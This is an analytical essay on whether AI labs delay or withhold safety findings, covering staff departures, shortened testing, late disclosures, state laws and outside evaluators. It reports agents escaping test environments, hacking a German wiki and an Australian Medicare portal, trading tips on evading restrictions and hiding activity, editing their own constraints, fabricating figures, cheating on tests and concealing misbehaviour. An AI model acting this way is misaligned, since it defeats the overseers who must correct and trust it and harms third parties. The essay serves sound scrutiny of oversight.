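| David Robinson | OpenAI | A culture too hurried for safety | No | OpenAI slows down when it needs to |

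### The departures Kokotajlo counted

Kokotajlo said in August 2024 that about 16 of OpenAI's 30 safety staff remained, which implies that about 14, or 47%, had left. They included Leike, Sutskever and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. Kokotajlo said the departures were not coordinated and described them as "people sort of individually giving up", though he could not speak for everyone's reasons for resigning.

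Interpreting the figure requires knowing how many people left the rest of OpenAI over the same period. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a fifth of other staff left. If safety researchers were equally likely to leave and each decided independently, about 6 of the 30 would be expected to go, and the chance of losing 14 or more would be about one in a thousand. If two fifths of other staff left instead, the expected loss would be 12, and the chance of losing 14 or more would be about 29%. Colleagues also influence one another, so the departure of two respected leaders and the closure of their team could have led to several of the 14 resignations.

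Kokotajlo gave no company-wide departure rate. Zeki Data's figures for Google DeepMind count hires as well as leavers, but they combine research with advanced engineering and do not isolate safety staff. A sound comparison would count how many of the people OpenAI employed on a given date remained a year later, separately for safety researchers and other staff.

The number also leaves out hiring. If OpenAI had recruited ten safety researchers by that August, the group would have shrunk from 30 to 26, although the newcomers might have had less experience or influence. Kokotajlo himself noted that some researchers had moved to other teams after OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, and that they could still do similar work there. Other employees worked on the safety of existing models. The same uncertainty arose in August 2026, when OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed the risks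 of its models. Gulf News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, calls for nuclear-level AI safeguards* reports that the company said it had distributed the team's responsibilities elsewhere.

Some of those who left OpenAI continued the same research at a competitor, including Leike and Schulman, who both joined Anthropic. They may have trusted Anthropic more, or it may have offered them better jobs. Either way, OpenAI had fewer people who could find faults in its unreleased models, even if the field as a whole lost nobody. This could reduce the number of unfavourable findings without any manager interfering in a paper.

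### What a resignation can prove

Departing researchers often know things that outsiders don't. Leike knew how much computing power his team had asked for and how much it received. Robinson had seen how OpenAI prepared its safety reports. Some also made sacrifices. Kokotajlo risked his equity, Engels turned down two rival labs, and O'Callahan gave up what he called handsome pay. These sacrifices make it hard to dismiss their complaints as insincere, especially since Hubinger and Marks expressed similar fears without leaving.

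The departing researchers gave convincing evidence that commercial aims compete with safety work. Leike said so about OpenAI and Marks about Anthropic, and both had led safety teams. But a lab can give its safety team too few chips, rush a product launch and still publish every result it has. In the statements the press reported, nobody in the table said commercial pressure had changed or stopped the publication of a particular study.

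Some of the departing researchers' warnings depend much less on inside knowledge than others. Experts openly disagree about whether AI will cause human extinction. In 2024, Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, all prominent AI researchers, thought the safety community exaggerated the danger. If they are right, Coxon and Chughtai could have resigned over a false alarm. But that would not undermine Leike's account of computing power, which came from his own experience.

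People who resign in protest are a biased sample of safety researchers. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist on a two-year leave at OpenAI, was still there when Leike left. He wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that he had decided to spend his remaining months doing his best for safety, for example by helping to bring watermarking into use. (A watermark is a hidden pattern that identifies text as written by a model.) Decisions to stay rarely make the news. If the large labs together employed 500 safety researchers and 2% resigned in protest each year, there would be ten public resignations, almost one a month, while 490 researchers stayed or left quietly. Those 490 might be content, or they might agree with the ten but need the salary.

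A lab that recruits people who worry about AI will probably have more protest resignations than a lab that avoids hiring them, and a lab with no safety team has no safety researchers to lose. The number of protest resignations is therefore a poor basis for ranking companies.

Publicity adds another bias. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk after Coxon's post. Researchers who left later had a larger audience and more reason to explain themselves, and reporters had more reason to look for them. Accounts of a wave of departures included O'Callahan's, though he said he was not part of it. The cluster of resignations that autumn therefore doesn't show that labs had suddenly begun to treat research worse.

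Some critics suspect that people who leave AI companies speak up only once they have made enough money. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reports in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) that, after Robinson's essay, one internet user proposed that everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how much equity they hold and how much they have cashed out. Disclosure would help readers judge a departing employee's motives, but wealth can also make a witness more reliable, because someone who has sold all her shares can criticise the company without losing money. If she still holds shares, her criticism is better evidence that she means it, because she has a financial reason to keep quiet.

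Confidentiality terms may explain why these statements contain so little detail. But a researcher could withhold the results of a study she worked on and still say, for example, that managers changed its conclusion. That might still worry a cautious lawyer, but it would be less risky than publishing the figures, and journalists and lawmakers would know what to ask the company.

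## Test results and incidents disclosed late or not at all

The haste Robinson described does the most damage in the weeks before a launch, when a lab runs its safety tests and writes the system card. A lab that shortens this period will probably find fewer faults, even if it publishes all it finds.

### Less time for tests

*OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) cites people familiar with the situation who said OpenAI's staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024. The Washington Post reported that the tests took one week. A member of OpenAI's Preparedness team told the Post the timing was "squeezed" but sufficient. OpenAI presented the model the day before Google's annual developer conference, and the Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to present before Google did.

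According to the Journal, an analysis after the launch found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs. OpenAI published a similar result in GPT-4o's system card on 8 August, 87 days after the launch, rating the model's text a marginal medium risk for persuasion. Its rules at the time allowed it to release medium-risk models, so an earlier result would not have stopped the launch. On this evidence, OpenAI published the finding late but did not withhold it.

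The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that OpenAI had further cut the time it allowed for safety testing. Eight people familiar with the process said staff and outside testers now had days for work that had once taken months. Some testers of o3 had less than a week, while testers of GPT-4 had six months. One GPT-4 tester said some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said automated tests had made the process more efficient.

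Automation could make up for some of the lost time. Suppose a model gives dangerous help once in 2,000 attempts, and testers make 500 attempts a day. They have an 89% chance of seeing the fault in nine days, but only a 39% chance in two. If software lets them make 5,000 attempts a day, they have a 99% chance in two days. But automated tests mostly cover dangers that someone has already thought of, so they may miss a capability that took people two months to notice.

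Neither newspaper described a completed result that OpenAI kept from the public.

### Late model cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, although it had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on significant new models. Tulsee Doshi, a Google product director, told TechCrunch that the company had tested the model but considered the release "experimental", and would publish a card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card about three weeks after the launch. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, called it sparse and said that outsiders couldn't use it to check whether Google was keeping its promises.

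The delay mattered more than the short card suggested, because the model had passed an early-warning threshold for assisting cyberattacks, though not the danger level itself. Google disclosed this in a fuller technical report that June, but subscribers had been using the model since March. Google either launched it before finishing the relevant tests or finished them and delayed disclosing an unfavourable finding. In either case, Google used the label "experimental" as a reason to postpone the card, even though people were already paying for access.

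OpenAI went further in April 2025 and published no system card for GPT-4.1. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was not a frontier model and did not need one. Both companies used their own definitions to decide when they owed the public a report, though neither case shows that a company deliberately withheld a result.

### The update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their anger and impulsive plans. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In an unusually frank review, OpenAI then reported that the update had done well in automated tests and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had responded well to it, and admitted in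 the review that "this was the wrong call".

OpenAI overruled the testers' doubts but disclosed them publicly within about a week of the launch. Willison (2025), a software developer, thought the biggest mistake was relying on automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' impressions. Managers often have good reason to trust numbers over a vague unease, but a test that measures what users like will favor a chatbot that flatters them, because people tend to like flattery.

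OpenAI had no pre-launch test for this behaviour, known as sycophancy. Its researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that users who tried the update were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. That would have given the company a commercial reason to favour the metrics, but it does not show that revenue drove the decision.

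### Two warnings about security

Emails give firmer evidence of a commercial motive in a later case. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems, two employees warned top executives that the company was not properly monitoring or securing its newest models during testing. Reporters saw the messages, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives told the employees that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time.

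Here too, executives overruled employees who had predicted a danger, to keep the release date. The employees' warning about weak monitoring closely matched what happened afterwards, though it was less specific than a failed test, and staff at large companies raise many concerns that come to nothing. The executives had no result to publish or suppress, because nobody had yet measured how often agents escaped.

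OpenAI published some of the early signs itself. In its report on the Hugging Face attack, it said that an internal team had noticed by late May that test models were exploiting a software flaw to reach the internet. Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company admitted "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI made this admission on 26 August, three months after the team's discovery and six weeks after the attack. Outside investigators published their findings the same day, so OpenAI would have found it hard to leave out the May discovery.

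### Shane Jones and DALL-E 3

Microsoft sells products built on OpenAI's models. One of its engineers, Shane Jones, said Microsoft had tried to silence him about a flaw in DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator. In December 2023 he found a way around the model's safeguards that let him make violent and sexual images. He told Microsoft on 1 December, and Microsoft referred him to OpenAI. On 14 December he posted a public letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to suspend the product.

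Jones said his manager then told him Microsoft's legal department wanted the letter taken down immediately and would explain why later. He deleted it but said he never received the explanation. He described this in a later letter to members of Congress and Washington State's attorney general, which GeekWire published in January 2024.

Microsoft told GeekWire that it had recommended he use its internal reporting channels so that it could test his concerns before he made them public. It said the technique did not get past the safety filters in its own image products. OpenAI said it had investigated the report as soon as it received it, and that the technique did not bypass its safety systems. In these statements, both companies dispute the finding, but neither denies that Microsoft asked him to remove the letter.

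Jones, writing under his own name, identified a specific flaw and described a specific attempt to stop him publicising it, which makes his account stronger than most of the complaints about blocked papers. Microsoft's motive is less certain. Its lawyers could have cited the custom of responsible disclosure, since Jones waited 13 days before publishing, while DeepMind's researchers waited 90 days before publishing their attack on ChatGPT. But that custom would justify removing a description of the technique much more easily than removing a request to suspend the product.

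In March 2024 Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board, this time about harmful images that Microsoft's Copilot Designer produced from ordinary requests. CNBC reproduced some of the results, and Microsoft then blocked several of the prompts. CNBC's tests suggest that Jones was a capable tester whose concerns deserved an answer, though they do not show that his DALL-E 3 technique worked.

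### The German wiki and the Medicare portal

OpenAI's agents left their test environments and acted on other people's systems several times in 2026. The record allows at least a rough estimate of how long the company took to tell anyone about two of these incidents. In one, agents took over DseWiki, a German website for programmers that anyone can edit. In the other, an agent broke into a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

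| | German wiki | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | From late May 2026 | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| OpenAI learned of it | June, or some weeks before September (accounts differ) | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told those affected | No published date | 10 September |
| The public learned | 4 September, from outside researchers and Reuters | 23 September, from Australia's prime minister |
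| OpenAI issued its own statement | 5 September | Apology on 28 September, after brief comments to the press |

Sydney Von Arx, who runs the safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd discovered the wiki activity in late August. They found that agents had made more than 15,000 edits, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. The agents exchanged tips on completing technical tasks, evading OpenAI's restrictions and hiding what they were doing. When a moderator began deleting the pages in June, the agents made backups.

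Accounts differ on when OpenAI found out. The outside researchers suspect June, because computers associated with OpenAI visited the wiki that month and the agents' posts then fell sharply, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026). Those visits could have been part of an investigation, or an employee might have looked at the site without understanding what the agents were doing. Reuters reported that officials had learned of it only "weeks" before its story of 4 September. Fortune summarized Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (2026) as finding that the company had stayed quiet for weeks, but in October Nolan wrote that it had reportedly known for months.

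OpenAI has conceded that it chose not to publish details of the activity, saying that it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. The newspaper adds that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after third parties had reported them.

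The explanation about similar behaviour is weak, because readers of a system card that said OpenAI's models sometimes cheat in tests would not have learned that the models had taken over a stranger's website. OpenAI later distinguished between reporting what its models tend to do and reporting incidents, and said it was "past time" to set standards for reporting incidents. It is unclear whether the company contacted the site's operator.

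Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept quiet about the misuse while executives dealt with the fallout from the Hugging Face attack. According to Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*, some employees wanted a closer investigation and reportedly met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It also said that the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack and would not have belonged in the report on that attack.

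The wiki is the best-supported case of withholding so far. Anyone could read the agents' posts, and OpenAI admits that it decided not to disclose the incident. Only the motive is in doubt. A commercial motive is an inference from timing. OpenAI announced its new model, Astra, the day before Reuters published, and a story about disobedient agents would have been unwelcome at any time that summer. Staff had just classified hundreds of strange agent behaviours as research questions, however, and might have sincerely classified this one the same way. The public found out because the agents had posted on an open website, which would not happen with most incidents inside a lab.

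### How Australia found out

The Medicare case is better documented because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November. OpenAI had asked an agent to research spending on medicines. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent hacked into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls the breach the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

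OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August, during a review of billions of earlier test and training runs. The Russian newspaper Kommersant dates the discovery to 11 August, which may reflect the time difference. OpenAI then waited 29 days before emailing Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It told ITPro (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*) that it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts".

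That reason would justify holding back a detailed public account, but it is much less convincing as a reason for not warning the portal's owner, who could have closed the hole in August. The email was only five paragraphs long, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met Altman earlier in September and said Altman had not mentioned the incident.

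OpenAI sent the email to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. This may have followed from its normal practice. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* says the company prefers to report weaknesses in other people's software to their security addresses. That suits a researcher who has noticed a bug, but OpenAI's own agent had already exploited this one to enter a government computer, and one would expect a phone call to someone senior.

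Australia was responsible for most of the delay after 10 September. Staff first read the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, rated its impact "low" and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September. The day before, the agency's head of cybersecurity had written that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent, because a minister's staff worried that the company might go public first. OpenAI's public silence in those last days is therefore weak evidence that it wanted to hide the breach.

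Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 23 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI wrote that "we also should have handled our response better". It said it had wanted to give agencies a detailed account but should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. It promised money for Australian cyber defences and a local task force. OpenAI later told the Australian inquiry that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

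Altman's admission was broader. He wrote that OpenAI had not reviewed and disclosed its agents' incidents as quickly as it wished, Lidovky.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila 53 obrázků uživatelů bez vědomí firmy, na stažení souborů pracuje* reports. The article is about another incident, in which agents posted 53 images from users' accounts on public image-sharing sites. By early October OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to unwanted activity by its agents. It would hardly have sent so many notices if it were still trying to conceal such incidents, although it was under heavy outside pressure by then.

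### OpenAI's disclosure rules

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI published a voluntary procedure for reporting misalignment, its word for model behaviour that departs from the intended goals, instructions or safety limits. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish incidents that need little further work within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. It set no deadline for complex cases, including those where it may have to notify a third party.

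Any OpenAI employee may flag an incident. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether to investigate and assess whether the public should be told. This at least gives a junior researcher a recognised way to ask for disclosure. If managers refused, the request would leave an internal record that an investigator could later obtain.

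The slow track's lack of a deadline is a serious weakness. If OpenAI had treated the Medicare breach as a minor investigation and counted from 12 August, it would have published by 28 August, almost two weeks before it emailed Services Australia. But the breach affected a third party and would probably have gone on the slow track. OpenAI said the same of the Hugging Face attack, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). So the incidents that would embarrass the company most are the most likely to have no time limit. Complex cases do need longer, but OpenAI could have promised a short preliminary notice while it investigated.

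OpenAI released six incident reports with the new rules. In one, an unreleased model added unauthorised instructions to the summaries it used to continue its own work, and some of these instructions told it to disregard its constraints. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI found 27 such summaries. Another model searched for leaked passwords to online services and used one without permission. It failed to get the earnings figures it was looking for, so it made them up.

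OpenAI published these unfavourable findings about its own models in some detail, but it disclosed several of them late. The oldest incident, in which a model uploaded a file to the internet in order to cite it, dated from October 2025, eleven months before the disclosure. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's admission that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". OpenAI had often waited until it could combine several cases in one report or add them to a new model's system card. That practice explains a delay without any intention to deceive, but it also lets a company choose a convenient time to disclose.

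OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* presents the six reports as examples and warns that they do not show how often such behaviour occurs. An outsider therefore cannot tell what share of its incidents the company published.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

OpenAI's competitors have also been slow to disclose incidents, though the dates are less complete. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The tests went back to April, so the longest disclosure delay was more than three months, similar to the delays in the wiki and Medicare portal cases.

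Google's Gemini reportedly entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026. The Ukrainian outlet bzh.life mentioned this in September, without saying when Google noticed or who made it public. The incident became public at most about four months after the test, but the sourcing is weak. The Indian Express reports that Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also disclosed incidents months after they happened, but it gives no dates.

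| Company | Incident | Time from incident to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Medicare portal | 97 days |
| OpenAI | German wiki | About 14 weeks from the first posts |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | More than three months for the earliest |
| Google | Three companies | Four months at most |
| Meta | Not specified | "Months" |

These intervals are a poor measure of concealment. A company cannot report an incident before it notices it, and OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice the Medicare breach. It would be fairer to count from the day each company found out, but only the Medicare case has a reasonably firm date for that. A lab that searches its old records thoroughly will also report more old incidents than one that never looks. Anthropic's record therefore does not prove that it is more or less candid than OpenAI.

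### What the law requires

California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. Besides the reports of critical safety incidents described earlier, it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. It also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and had reasonable grounds. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. A lab could therefore break the law by deliberately understating a weapons finding in a system card.

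The Medicare breach probably falls outside the duty to report incidents, because nobody died or was injured. The wiki is less clear, because the agents discussed how to hide from OpenAI, which might trigger the clause on models that deceive their developers. But a company lawyer could plausibly argue that cheating on technical tasks doesn't materially raise catastrophic risk. The reports are confidential, so the public might never learn whether OpenAI filed one.

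The EU's AI Act has obliged developers of the most capable models since August 2025 to report serious incidents to its AI Office without undue delay. The accompanying code of practice, which is voluntary, sets deadlines that run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
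- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents does not fit the categories of security breach or serious harm. The Medicare intrusion looks more like a breach, and a five-day reporting limit would have expired on 17 August. But the agent was internal and the victim was in Australia, so the code may not have applied. Developers send incident reports to the AI Office and do not have to publish them.

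OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets such duties, includes a section on reporting critical safety incidents externally. Kommersant reports that Australia may add a duty to tell the authorities about security breaches within 72 hours of discovering them. That duty would have applied to the Medicare breach, which OpenAI knew about for 29 days before Services Australia did.

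### Subpoenas and court records

Officials who can demand documents could answer questions that former staff and journalists cannot, and several inquiries are under way. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026 after the Hugging Face attack. He has since subpoenaed the company for details of its models' security and risks (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The Federal Trade Commission is examining safety practices at OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs. In June several states jointly subpoenaed OpenAI about the safety of ChatGPT's users (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). OpenAI promised to respond constructively.

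The accounts of these inquiries describe demands for information but no conclusions, and none mentions officials finding a safety result that was altered or held back. This is weak evidence in the labs' favour, because most of the inquiries began only in the second half of 2026 and the companies may still be handing over files.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that it compressed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into one week to launch before Google. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. If the case produces the original test plan, it could show any tests OpenAI dropped and who decided to drop them. The allegation has not been proven, and it concerns tests that were not run rather than results that were withheld.

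In a deposition from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, made public in autumn 2025, Ilya Sutskever discussed a 52-page memo in which he had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" to colleagues. The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported a related accusation, that Altman wrongly told a senior colleague the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from a safety review. If that is true, he tried to skip a step that might have produced findings. The passages in the press do not describe him suppressing a completed finding, though the court record may contain relevant exhibits that journalists did not report.

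Litigation can reveal unpublished research, as a case about Meta's social networks suggests. *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (Reuters, 2025) describes a 2020 study called Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. School districts suing Meta and other companies allege in the filings that Meta ended the work and did not publish the result. A Meta spokesman said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed. The research did not concern AI models, but the filings identify the finding and quote employees who objected to keeping it quiet, which is more than any of the AI cases has yet produced. The filings came out five years after the study.

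## Outside evaluators and the companies' right to edit

The Facebook study became public through a lawsuit, five years late. Outside evaluators can see a lab's evidence much sooner, sometimes while a model is still in training, but they need the lab's permission, and in return they sign agreements that limit what they may publish.

### How an outside assessment works

An evaluator who wants to find out whether a new model hides its mistakes from users first has to agree on the question with the lab. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm claims about a model's safety or add evidence to them. Such assessments start from the company's claims, so they may not test for faults the company has made no claim about. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that in September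 2026 OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work.

Some arrangements give outside evaluators more control. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes three Google DeepMind researchers who wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Under that arrangement, Google can't prepare its model for particular questions.

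The lab also decides what the evaluator can examine and for how long. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with a lot of technical expertise, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but could not verify the final version of its safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own external testing had confirmed that the safeguards worked, but outsiders could not check this claim.

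Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

The lab usually reads the evaluator's draft. Depending on the agreement, it may approve the whole text, ask for certain passages to be removed, or only read the draft before publication. In one of its September principles, OpenAI also asks for time to fix findings before they are published, Constantin reports. This delay makes sense for a security hole, since an early report would help attackers, but less sense for a chatbot that lies about its mistakes, because its users need the warning and the report wouldn't help anyone break into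 anything.

Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, makes a similar distinction. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, it gives developers advance notice of serious security vulnerabilities that have a feasible technical fix, and it puts most problems with a model's behaviour in a separate category. A waiting period that covered both could let a lab launch its product before an embarrassing result appeared.

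If a lab removes something from a report, the evaluator might not be free to tell readers. An evaluator who can write "OpenAI removed the evidence for this conclusion" gives readers a reason to ask for that evidence. Without that right, the conclusion will look badly supported, or, if the lab removed the conclusion itself, readers will never learn that it existed.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

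METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard nondisclosure agreement. OpenAI gave METR the finished model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and updated answers to a questionnaire. At the top of its post, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text.

METR explained in a footnote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that reviewers would look for confidential material and intellectual property, and would not judge conclusions about safety. METR says it changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone because of the review. It also thinks a developer's checking that a report doesn't accidentally reveal secrets is very reasonable. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

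The post still contained bad news. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its software tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. The main measurement was how long a task the model could complete in half of its attempts, based on the time a skilled person would need. METR got about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and it considered neither number reliable. It also reported that the model concealed misbehaviour.

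OpenAI approved all this, so its staff did not use the right of approval to keep out everything unfavourable. But the post suited the company in some ways. METR called it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported the bad behaviour, and did not think the model had reached OpenAI's most serious danger level for self-improvement. A draft with the opposite findings, based on confidential data, would have been a much harder test of an informal understanding.

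### The Frontier Risk Report

A month earlier, METR had published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) under better terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, it wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they received a courtesy draft a week before publication. METR made minor edits in response, to correct details or add information.

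METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it, though it admitted that judging importance was subjective. The companies also removed "interesting pieces of color" that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark those cuts in the text. Readers therefore don't have all the evidence for METR's conclusions and must rely on its word that the missing material would not change them.

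Any company could also withdraw silently, for any reason, until it approved the use of its non-public information. Since the private reports came before that approval, a company could apparently read what METR had written about it and then leave. If METR had privately found alarming problems at two of six companies and one of those two had left, the public report would have covered five companies, with alarming problems at one, and readers would not have known about the sixth. There is still a case for allowing this, because a company that can leave quietly has less to lose by joining, and METR was trying out a process that had no established template.

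METR acknowledged that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the core assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. METR linked these decisions to its need for good working relationships with the companies, which had also led it to offer the silent exit and to challenge redactions only if they seemed fairly important. It said it still stood by its conclusions.

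Any careful editor would cut a weak claim that has little to do with the subject. But METR does not say whether it would have cut an equally weak claim that flattered a company. If it would have kept that claim, the report is less critical of the companies than the evidence warrants, even though no company asked for a change.

The lack of comparisons between companies is probably a greater loss to readers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises the findings for its supporters, notes that the companies' systems for monitoring AI agents varied in quality. It does not identify which company's system was worst, though that information might help a customer choose between Claude and Gemini.

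METR's main conclusion was that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without anyone's knowledge or permission, though they could not have made it very robust. It also found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish them. But these unflattering findings were spread over four competitors, and each may have found that easier to accept than being criticized alone.

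### The Hugging Face inquiry and the monitoring pilot

OpenAI gave evaluators much less time after the Hugging Face attack. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. They first had two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, or at most 18 person-days.

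The agents had left far more material than three people could read in that time, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged in their report that these agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, which gives the magazine a reason to be hard on the company, but its figure of six days matches Nolan's.

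The short visit may have affected the report more than OpenAI's redactions or the later changes of emphasis and tone did. Evaluators may be able to complain when a company redacts something they found, but they can't report what is in a log they didn't have time to reach.

METR and Redwood accepted stricter publication terms for another project that summer. Each sent a researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to test how the company monitored its own agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

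OpenAI received a 61-page report on this work, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI had the right to redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose redacted material. They reported finding several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

There are good reasons not to publish 61 pages on the weaknesses of a security system, but it is harder to see why the evaluators could not describe the redactions in general terms. A sentence such as "OpenAI removed two paragraphs about how long the flaw had existed" would give an attacker almost nothing, and the public would learn that the company had cut something other than technical detail. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

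The evaluators saw more of OpenAI's internal code in this pilot than in the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, but had less freedom to write about it than in the Frontier Risk Report. A lab has an understandable reason to offer more access in exchange for tighter limits on publication, since evaluators who have read its code could accidentally reveal more. However, evaluators may then have to be most vague about the subjects they know best.

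### Anthropic's employee-like access for METR

Anthropic's arrangement avoids much of this exchange. METR tried an early form of it in the spring, when one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's agents. METR published the unfavourable results along with the Frontier Risk Report. Its embedded team now has the highest of Anthropic's three tiers, so it can publish without approval and question redactions in public.

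Even this "employee-like" access excludes legally privileged documents. A lawyer's advice on whether to disclose an incident would probably be privileged, so METR could see the incident and still not learn the company's motive for not disclosing it, which is the hardest part of a withholding case to prove.

### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

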